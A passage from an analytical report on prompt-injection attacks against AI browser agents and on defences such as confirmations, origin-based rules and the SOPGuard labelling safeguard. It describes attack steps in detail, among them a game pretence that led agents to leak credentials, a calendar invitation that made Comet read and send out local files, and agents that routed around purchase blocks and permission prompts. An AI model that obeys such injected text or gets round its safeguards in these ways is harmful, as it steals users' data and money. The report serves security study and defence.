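In June 2026 LayerX, the firm that had published CometJacking, demonstrated an attack it called BioShocking. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it succeeded against all six browser agents tested: OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Anthropic's Claude extension, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. A malicious page convinced each agent that it was playing a game in which its usual rules did not apply. The agent then copied login credentials from a GitHub repository that the user could open and sent them to the attacker. None of the agents treated this as a breach of its rules. LayerX used a harmless text file in place of real credentials.

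OpenAI fixed the flaw in Atlas. Perplexity closed LayerX's report without acting, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not reply. Anthropic attempted a fix, but LayerX said it failed.

LayerX's six-out-of-six result is a count of products, not a success rate across attempts. LayerX was looking for a page that worked, so a page that succeeded on the fiftieth try would count the same as one that succeeded every time. To estimate how often attacks succeed, testers have to choose the attacks beforehand and count every failure. The demonstration does prove that the weakness existed in six products with their normal protections, which is enough for a vendor to start work on a fix.

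LayerX's success is also unlikely to be a fluke. The most widely successful template in the March competition used a similar pretence, that the model was inside a simulation, and worked on models from several developers. Anthropic's near-zero results are compatible with LayerX's success, because a test measures only the attacks it includes.

### How far training can go

Part of the case for training is that, on the same harder test with no other safeguards, the attack success rate against Anthropic's models fell from 17.6% for Opus 4.5 to 3.8% for Opus 5. Training also covers attacks that rules about websites cannot easily stop, such as the leak within Instagram that Trail of Bits demonstrated, and it lets an agent keep the login it needs to handle an inbox.

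Critics reply that when a developer trains a model against known attacks, attackers adapt. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work in which adaptive attacks easily defeated defences that had reported attack success rates of 0%. Anthropic's results partly support this, since Opus 4.5's safeguards looked strong on one test and nearly useless on the next. Anthropic's description of the current test also suggests that red-teamers supplied the attacks in advance. If so, the zeros on that test do not show how well the finished product would resist an attacker who could study it and try again.

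A low rate is not a guarantee, as critics say, but some of their conclusions rest on older models. Willison's verdict on the 11.2% rate was reasonable in 2025. At 0.3%, with failures causing only minor harm, training plus screening may be good enough for many everyday tasks. It is still a poor basis for giving an agent access to a company's bank account, because a motivated attacker would keep attacking that one target.

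According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that nobody may ever fully solve prompt injection. Gavish (2026) writes for Google's security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". A clean result on 129 scenarios is not enough to support The Decoder's headline that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers.

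### Injections on live websites

Researchers carried out almost every attack described so far. Security teams searched the public web for injected text to find out whether anyone else was attempting such attacks.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes 12 cases on live sites and 22 techniques for hiding or wording injected instructions. Four cases were attempts to spend a visitor's money through an assistant. One was meant to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, and the others to make a donation, buy running shoes and buy a paid subscription. These attacks would need an agent with access to the visitor's payment or login accounts, which browser agents often have.

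The clearest case of fraud targeted an automated advertisement checker rather than a user's assistant. A page selling "military" glasses with a fake discount and invented comments contained 24 separate injections, all meant to make the checker approve it. Unit 42, which first reported the page in December 2025, knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked against a checker in use.

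Much of the rest was minor. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make an assistant produce irrelevant output, and one blog author asked for the word "cabbage" five million times. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2%. Unit 42 rates these as critical because it has little information on what worked and so judges severity by what the author wanted. A hidden line telling an assistant to delete its database gets the top rating even if no assistant that reads the page has a database to delete. The study therefore supports the claim that attackers are "actively" weaponising the method in the sense that they are trying to, but it does not show that they got results.

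Google searched a much larger and better-defined collection, Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion pages a month. It looked for typical injection phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because security articles quote the same phrases. The real injections were mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business, or efforts to keep AI systems away from a site. A few were meant to steal data, and at least one of those looked like an experiment by the site's owner. Google found no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

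Malicious injections rose by 32% between the November 2025 and February 2026 copies of the archive. Google describes the category as small but gives no absolute number, so the increase shows little about scale. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more valuable targets and attackers automate their work.

In the same week of April, Forcepoint, another security company, published *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which lists ten injections on live sites. Their aims included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing the keys that programs use to log in. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* concluded from the two reports that the open web is slowly filling with traps for AI agents. That fairly describes the attempts, but it doesn't follow that many agents fall into the traps.

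These searches are better at finding crude attacks than sophisticated ones. Google and Forcepoint both started by looking for stock phrases for telling a model to ignore its instructions. Both would probably have missed the note that led Hossen's agents to approve a stranger's application, because it read like an ordinary office message. Google's archive also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, so it contains no private email, calendar invitations or shared documents, which EchoLeak and several later attacks used.

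### From attempts to victims

By August 2026 there were signs of more organised interest. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported on the 13th that criminals were developing tools to inject instructions into AI agents. Such tools could let people without much skill copy what the researchers had done. But a tool in development, like a hidden line on a web page, is evidence only of intent.

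Neither Unit 42 nor Google confirms that any of the injections it found took a person's data or money through an assistant. This is limited reassurance, because a successful attack leaves little to report. The sites involved receive requests that look like the user's own, and the competition showed that an agent can take a harmful action and then give the user an ordinary answer. Anthropic collects attacks from real-world monitoring, so developers probably see some attempts that outsiders cannot, but it does not say whether any succeeded.

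The best-documented use by real businesses remains much milder than theft: the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft reported in February 2026.

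## 2026: Limits on what a hijacked assistant can do with the session

Some injected text will get past any model, so the damage also depends on what the assistant can do afterwards. In 2026 the security firm Zenity published two rounds of attacks on browser agents under the name PleaseFix. In the first, announced on 3 March, a calendar invitation made Perplexity's Comet read files on the user's computer (Zenity, 2026). The second, in August, covered five browser agents, and several of its attacks were much harder to rule out.

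### A calendar invitation that reached the user's files

A browser can open files on the computer it runs on as well as web pages. An ordinary browser opens these files only when the user types or clicks a file's address. Comet's agent could open the same addresses by itself whenever it judged that a task required it.

Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes how its researchers used this. They sent the victim an invitation to a job interview, with ordinary details at the top and instructions to the agent far below, where few people would scroll. The attack began when the user asked Comet to accept the meeting:

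1. Comet read the whole invitation and followed it to the attacker's website, which presented the next steps as part of accepting.
2. The website sent Comet to the computer's folders to look for a particular file, which held login details.
3. Comet opened the file and read it.
4. Comet then opened an address on the attacker's site that contained the file's contents.

Zenity calls the technique "intent collision" because the agent merges the user's request and the attacker's instructions into one plan. In one version, Comet warned the user only after it had sent the data, and in another it worked in the background and gave no warning. The researchers refined the invitation by sending drafts to their own account until it worked with many different user requests, and a real attacker could do the same.

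Zenity reported the flaw to Perplexity on 22 October 2025, and Perplexity rated it critical. Perplexity's first fix, on 23 January 2026, barred the agent from opening local files regardless of the model's output. Four days later, Zenity found that the agent could still open them through a type of address that displays a page's source code. Perplexity blocked that too, and on 13 February Zenity confirmed that the attack no longer worked.

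This is a good fix. The ban is in the browser's code, so it does not depend on how a model interprets an invitation. Users lose little, since they can still open their files themselves and few web tasks require an agent to open them. But such bans cover only the routes that somebody thought of, as the failed first attempt shows.

### Five browser agents in August

Zenity presented the second round at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August 2026. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports a total of more than 20 security issues in products from five companies. The table uses results from SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* (2026) and Zenity's own accounts.

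| Browser agent | What Zenity's researchers made it do | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Comet | Read local files and take over the computer; steal passwords from the 1Password password manager | Banned access to local files |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Send messages to all the user's contacts; buy goods; make private GitHub repositories public | Acknowledged the risk and says it deployed an update |
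| Claude for Chrome | Copy the user's mail; share the user's Google Drive files; take over accounts | Closed the report as "informative" |
| Edge with Copilot | Open a website that ran malware in the background | Did not fix everything reported |
| Chrome with Gemini | Delete servers in the user's Amazon cloud account | Fixed everything reported |

Zenity considered Atlas the best protected of the five. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes attacks in which the attacker only had to comment on a popular X post. When a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned there, the comment led the agent to the attacker's website. In one demonstration, Atlas then opened WhatsApp in the browser and sent a phishing message from the victim's account to every contact. In the other, it went to Amazon, filled the basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. Both are zero-click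 attacks, but they need the user to make an ordinary request.

The WhatsApp attack had to get past four safeguards. Atlas checked whether a page looked malicious, whether its text contained injected instructions, and whether the user meant to act on a sensitive site. The model was also instructed to ask before sending a message. All four safeguards depended on a model's judgement, and the researchers bypassed each of them. Atlas kept displaying its sensitive-site warning while it sent the messages.

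The Amazon attack ran into a different kind of limit when Atlas would not press the final purchase button. After a couple of days of trying, Zenity concluded that OpenAI had written the limit into the code. The researchers got around it by having Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to complete the order, which Rufus did. Rufus was working normally, since the request came from the customer's logged-in session.

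Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack on Claude for Chrome (now called Claude in Chrome) that began with an email. The user only had to ask for a summary of recent messages. Text in one of them led Claude to run the attacker's code in the user's session. That code copied the inbox and gave the attacker access to every file in the user's Google Drive, and that access would have continued after a password change. The researchers also took over the user's Slack, X and Claude.ai accounts, whose login and reset codes arrived in the mailbox. Brave had used a login code in the same way against Comet a year earlier. The attack on Claude depended on the extension's ability to run scripts in any page the user has open, which Roesner and Kohlbrenner had already identified as a risk.

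### What the vendors said

Google fixed every flaw that Zenity reported and paid a $1,000 reward. SC Media writes that it was the only one of the five companies to fix them all. The others said they could not reproduce some of the flaws, had seen them before, or did not think them worth fixing. Zenity (2026) adds in its conference summary that some vendors treated the behaviour as intended.

Anthropic received its first report on 27 December 2025 and closed it a month later as informative, a label for reports a company does not intend to act on as vulnerabilities. It told Zenity that a second report, on the account takeovers, was not eligible for its disclosure programme. Zenity wrote in August that the weaknesses "persist to this day", and Anthropic does not appear to have announced a fix aimed at them since.

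Sources disagree about whether OpenAI has fixed the Atlas attacks. Zenity reported both attacks on 11 January 2026, and OpenAI replied on 17 February that injection carried "meaningful risks". Zenity says there is no patch, because the agent is designed to read content and act on it. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* also described the findings as unpatched. But The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED the company had deployed an update earlier in the year "to address the issue". OpenAI says the same protections now apply in the ChatGPT app.

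Both statements could be true, because an update may have stopped the demonstrated attacks without fixing their cause. Zenity's published timeline ends with the February reply, so it does not show whether the attacks still worked in August. Earlier training does not seem to have solved the problem either. OpenAI announced in December 2025 that it had given Atlas a model newly trained against injections, and Zenity's report came weeks later, though its researchers may have done some of the work on the older version.

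OpenAI closed Atlas four days after the conference talk. According to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026), the company had found it harder to get people to change browsers than to add Atlas's features to the browsers they already used. OpenAI did not give security as the reason.

Zenity sells security products for AI agents, so it benefits when people see the problem as large and permanent, and it announced $125 million in new funding the same week. It also published no success rates. Still, Perplexity reproduced the Comet flaw and Google fixed what Zenity reported to it, which is good evidence that the findings were real.

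### Flaws that a rule can close

Comet's access to local files was a flaw that a rule could fix, because the product did not need that access. Atlas's ability to send WhatsApp messages is harder to restrict, because people use browser agents to write messages and fill shopping baskets. A rule that stopped a hijacked agent from doing these things would also stop it from doing them for the user. A narrower rule would still make the agent less useful.

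Claude's case lies between the two. An agent that manages a calendar or drafts email replies has to read pages, click and type, but it rarely has to run its own scripts inside a mailbox. Programmers use that ability to debug web pages, so removing it would have a downside, but Anthropic could restrict it to sites the user names. That restriction would have blocked the code in Zenity's attack without affecting most office tasks. Calling the report merely informative therefore seems wrong, even if nobody can fully prevent the injection that started the attack.

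OpenAI had set stricter limits in Atlas. Its help page, quoted in Futurism's *Agent Grift*, said that the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, read the computer's files or use saved passwords. Zenity's WhatsApp and Amazon attacks broke none of those limits because they used clicking and typing, which a browser agent must be able to do.

Even a sound rule can fail to cover every way data can leave, as happened with the limits on outgoing requests in OpenAI's Lockdown Mode. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* reported that crafted content could get around the mode through ChatGPT's feature for previewing web code and leak the user's chats. OpenAI has patched the flaw. A vendor that relies on such rules has to check each new feature against them.

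### Asking the user first

The most common limit on a browser agent is a confirmation, which requires the user's approval before a sensitive step. This can stop an action the user never asked for, and the agent stays useful because the user can still approve the step. Confirmations take only the user's time and attention.

A confirmation works only if code outside the model enforces it. In Atlas, the rule to ask before sending a message was part of the model's instructions, so an attacker who could mislead the model could also get round the rule. Zenity found a related weakness in Claude's "ask before acting" setting. Running a script did not need the site approval that other actions needed, and injected text could add a site to the plan Claude showed the user for approval. In May 2026 Anthropic added permission prompts to the extension after LayerX's ClaudeBleed report, but LayerX got round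 them within three hours by switching the extension to the mode that does not ask, according to AI Central's *Open Sesame!* (2026).

A permission prompt also protects users only if they read it. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks* warns that people may become used to granting permission without looking closely. In an Anthropic experiment, most of the paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command, which suggests that this happens quickly. Trail of Bits has the same doubt about showing users the exact text of each document before it goes to the model. This might work for short texts, but few people would read a long document for hidden instructions, and the step could become "security theater".

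Confirmations should be few, because people who are asked 50 times a day learn to press the button without reading. Each one should show what is about to happen, such as the recipient's name and the amount of money.

### Blocking sites and removing the login

A vendor can also block the agent from certain kinds of sites, as Anthropic did with financial services in Claude for Chrome. If the block works from a list of addresses, a hijacked agent cannot open the user's bank site, whatever the injected text contains, but the agent also cannot pay a bill there when the user asks.

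It is difficult to choose which sites to block. Zenity's researchers needed only a mailbox to take over three other accounts, though a mailbox seems less sensitive than a bank. Blocking webmail would have prevented this, but it would also have removed one of the main reasons for having the agent. Atlas tried to avoid the choice by judging whether the user intended to act on a sensitive site. This kept WhatsApp available, but an attacker could still influence the judgement.

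Atlas offered a stricter limit, an optional logged-out mode in which the agent visited every site without the user's logins. Trail of Bits recommends separating the agent completely by giving it its own browser instance, with separate cookies, history and storage. This also prevents a hijacked agent from logging the user in to an attacker's account.

The attacks on WhatsApp, Amazon and Gmail would all have failed if the assistant had had no session to use. An attacker could still alter a summary or steal what the user had typed into the chat. But without a session, the assistant can't do any task that needs an account. Trail of Bits suggests letting users log in again inside the agent's browser when a task requires it, which adds work but exposes only the accounts they open there. OpenAI's plans after Atlas included a cloud browser for agents, which could similarly limit exposure if people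 log in to few sites in it.

### An account of the agent's own

An agent could also have its own account, as a human office assistant does, with only the access its work requires. A company might give it a mailbox where staff forward messages they want handled, permission to see free and busy times in their calendars, and a payment card with a low limit. A hijacked agent could then misuse only those things. Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy follows the same logic.

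Giving an agent its own account also helps investigators, because a site's log then shows which actions were the agent's. When the agent works in the user's session, the log shows the user's name beside everything the attacker did.

Many services make it difficult to give an agent its own limited access. A shop or social network usually gives each person one login with full powers, so a shopper can't let somebody else fill a basket without also letting them pay. Somebody must also set up the permissions and keep them narrow. The agent in Levi's GitLost test had its own access but still leaked a private file because that access was too broad. Trail of Bits proposes a similar limit in software, with a separate tool for each service, such as Gmail, instead of one tool that can open any site. The agent then can't do much outside those services, but a vendor might have to build dozens of tools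 and would always be missing some.

### Limits based on origins

The same-origin policy does not restrict an agent that reads one site and types into another. Google and Trail of Bits have each proposed a way to extend it.

Google described a design called Agent Origin Sets in December 2025, when it was preparing to let Gemini act on pages in Chrome. For each task, a check separate from the agent decides which origins are relevant. The agent may read pages from some of them, and may click and type only on a smaller group. Content from any other origin should not reach the model, even when a permitted page embeds it. The check does not read web pages, so injected text cannot influence it directly.

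An agent comparing two hotels could then read both sites and book on one, but a hostile review could not send it to the user's mailbox. The design protects the mailbox less when the task requires it, because its origin is then on the list. Google's first version controlled only the sites on which the agent could act, which may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Gemini in Chrome would still read an embedded page from another origin. Zenity's researchers had more trouble with Chrome than with the other browsers and struggled even to make Gemini open a malicious address, though other safeguards may account for that.

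Trail of Bits proposed a stricter rule, under which the browser keeps a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation and counts each attached file as a separate origin. The rule needs no judgement about relevance.

| Origins in the conversation | Requests the agent may make |
|---|---|
| None | To any site |
| One | Only to that origin |
| Two or more | None |

The last line follows because once a language model's input contains text from several origins, nobody can tell which of them influenced what the model does next. Trail of Bits would allow a web search only at the start of a conversation, because the results mix many sources and the search terms can leak data.

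This rule would have stopped Brave's attack at the first step, because Comet could not have opened Perplexity's site or Gmail after reading the Reddit page. It would also have kept Comet from following the calendar invitation to the attacker's website. But an agent that had read one shop's price could not open a second shop to compare it, so the rule is too strict for a general browser agent. The user's own messages do not count as an origin, so a hostile page could still receive whatever the user had typed earlier if it were the only origin in the conversation. An attack that stays inside one site, like the one Trail of Bits carried out through Instagram messages, would also remain possible.

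### SOPBench: how often agents carry data across

Wang and colleagues looked for a less restrictive rule. Their tests of Atlas and Comet, in which text on one page led the agent to write out private data from another, are part of a benchmark called SOPBench. The benchmark pairs ten kinds of page that hold private information (shopping, banking, airline, email, calendar, messaging, human resources, document, insurance and pharmacy sites) with five where an attacker might place text (X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms), giving 50 combinations.

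The researchers counted a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted. They counted a partial leak as a success for the browser, so the true leakage rates may be somewhat higher.

Besides Atlas and Comet, the tests covered three open-source agents, VisualWebArena, SeeAct and BrowserOS, with three OpenAI models and 100 runs of each combination. The five browsers together used six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Atlas and Comet leaked in roughly 60–67% of the runs reported earlier, while the open-source agents leaked in 3% to 100% of runs, depending on the model and the pair of pages.

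The lowest figure, 3%, came from BrowserOS running GPT-5.4, when the attacker's text was on a Reddit page and the data came from a human resources site. The same browser and model leaked nine of the ten kinds of data into Google Forms in every run. The table gives their average rates over all ten kinds of data on two other sites. The last column shows the rates after a second model repeatedly rewrote the attacker's text to make it work better.

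| Page with the attacker's text | Text written by hand | Text refined by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 20.4% | 53.5% |
| X | 53.9% | 69.0% |

BrowserOS warns its model about prompt injection, which may be why it did better than the older agents. With GPT-5.4-mini, SeeAct leaked in more than 80% of runs on 32 of the 50 combinations, while BrowserOS did so on 21. But BrowserOS's leak rate on Reddit more than doubled when the attacker made an effort, so it doesn't offer much protection.

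A language model generated most of the pages, so the tests do not show how real sites and real users would fare. On a smaller set of saved copies of real pages, BrowserOS leaked data in 40–100% of runs, which suggests that the artificial pages did not make the attack unusually easy.

### SOPGuard: labels that follow the data

Wang and colleagues then added a safeguard to BrowserOS, which they call SOPGuard. It records where each piece of data came from and checks that record before the agent writes anything:

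1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with a label that gives the page's origin.
2. When the agent produces something new, such as an average of figures from a bank page, SOPGuard asks the model which stored items it used. The new item receives all of their labels.
3. When the agent is about to type into a page, SOPGuard compares the labels on the text with the page's own origin.
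4. If any label differs, SOPGuard pauses the agent and shows the user a message that names the two origins, with buttons to approve or deny.

In symbols, if J is the set of stored items that the agent used to produce a text x, and Oⱼ is the set of labels on item j, then the labels on x are the union of those sets:

Oₓ = ⋃ Oⱼ, for all j in J

SOPGuard asks the user whenever Oₓ contains an origin other than that of the page the agent is writing to.

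The second step is the difficult one. A browser could avoid it by giving every new text the labels of everything the agent has read so far, much as Trail of Bits' rule treats a conversation. That would catch every transfer, but after the agent visited a bank, even posting a comment about a news story on the same news site would trigger a warning. Wang and colleagues instead had the model work out the sources, and compared its answers with those of human annotators.

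The agreement score is the number of origins in both sets divided by the number in either. If a text came only from the bank and the model listed the bank and a shop, the score is 1/2. GPT-5.4 and o3 scored at least 0.955 on average with two to ten origins. Listing every origin scored consistently low. GPT-5.4-mini scored somewhat lower than the two larger models, so the safeguard may not suit a browser that uses a small, cheap model.

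With SOPGuard on, BrowserOS committed no violations on SOPBench, with or without an attacker. It completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, and its average running time rose by between 2.07% and 5.79%. The largest increase was from 54.88 to 58.06 seconds. The extra questions to the model also cost money.

Filters did much worse in the same study. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors that look for injected text on a page, and none had low rates of both missed attacks and false alarms. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the hostile pages but raised false alarms on 6–44% of the clean ones, depending on the site. DataSentinel missed every hostile page on X and Discord. The detectors also couldn't catch the leak from an embedded page, which happens without injected text.

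### What the zero leaves out

The same researchers wrote the benchmark and the safeguard, and they say stronger attacks may be possible. They tried some, using text meant to make the model misjudge where its data came from. If the model concludes that a bank balance came from the attacker's page, the labels match and SOPGuard does not ask. On 100 sampled cases, the hand-written versions made almost no difference, and the refined ones raised the violation rate slightly. SOPGuard is therefore much harder to fool than the agent alone, but its second step still relies on a model that has read the attacker's text.

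The zero violation rate excludes transfers that the user approves, because the researchers' definition treats them as the user's own acts. A person who approved every message could lose all the data in the benchmark, and the rate would still be zero. Wang and colleagues do not examine how real people respond to confirmation requests, and the evidence on such requests suggests that many approvals would be careless.

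SOPGuard also acts only when the agent writes, for example with tools that fill in a field or type text. The Comet invitation sent data out by opening a web address that contained the data, so a complete version of SOPGuard would have to check addresses as well. The labels don't differ when the harm stays within one site, because a hijacked agent that deletes a mailbox, or approves a stranger's application as Hossen's agents did, moves no private data from one origin to another.

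### Paying an emailed invoice

A single example makes these limits easier to compare. Suppose Tomasz, who runs a small bakery, asks his browser agent to pay a €1,840 invoice that his flour supplier has emailed. An attacker has sent him a copy of a real invoice. The copy shows the supplier's account number but contains hidden instructions for the agent to use another one.

With the user's full session, the agent opens the mailbox, reads the invoice, opens the bank's site and pays the attacker. The attacker doesn't need to extract any data, and the bank receives a genuine request from its customer's browser. The attacker's hidden text might also raise the amount or have the agent forward other emails. Some banks compare the recipient's name with the account number, or ask for a second approval before paying a new recipient, and either check could stop the payment.

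A logged-out agent can't read Tomasz's mail or make payments from his bank account, so he has to download the invoice, give it to the agent, and type the details into the bank's form himself. The hidden text can still make the agent report the wrong account number, but he can check the number against the invoice. Using the agent this way saves him almost no work.

With origin labels, the agent keeps both sessions and SOPGuard checks what it types.

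| What the agent tries to do | Data comes from | Data goes to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the supplier's account number | Mailbox | Bank | Asks Tomasz |
| Enter the attacker's account number | Mailbox | Bank | Asks Tomasz, with the same message |
| Enter his bank balance in the attacker's web form | Bank | Attacker's site | Asks Tomasz, naming a site he does not know |
| Forward another supplier's email to the attacker | Mailbox | Mailbox | Does not ask |

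The labels are most useful in the third case, because the message is strange enough to make him stop. They cannot help him in the second, because both account numbers came from his mailbox and the warning shows only the origins. The number of warnings makes this worse. If he pays 30 invoices a month and the agent fills in four fields for each, he could see 120 such messages for genuine payments, and a hostile invoice would add four more that look the same.

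Google's lists would prevent the fourth case if Chrome let the agent read the mailbox but not act in it, though the agent could still pay the wrong account. Under Trail of Bits' rule, the agent could not access the bank after reading the email, so Tomasz would be safe but the invoice would go unpaid. If the agent had its own bank account holding €2,000, he could lose no more than that.

For this task, a narrower rule would be better than any of these. The bank could let the agent pay only recipients that Tomasz has already saved, and require him to add new ones himself. Payments to his supplier, who is already saved, would go through, while a payment to the attacker would fail even if Tomasz noticed nothing. He would have extra work only when he changed suppliers.
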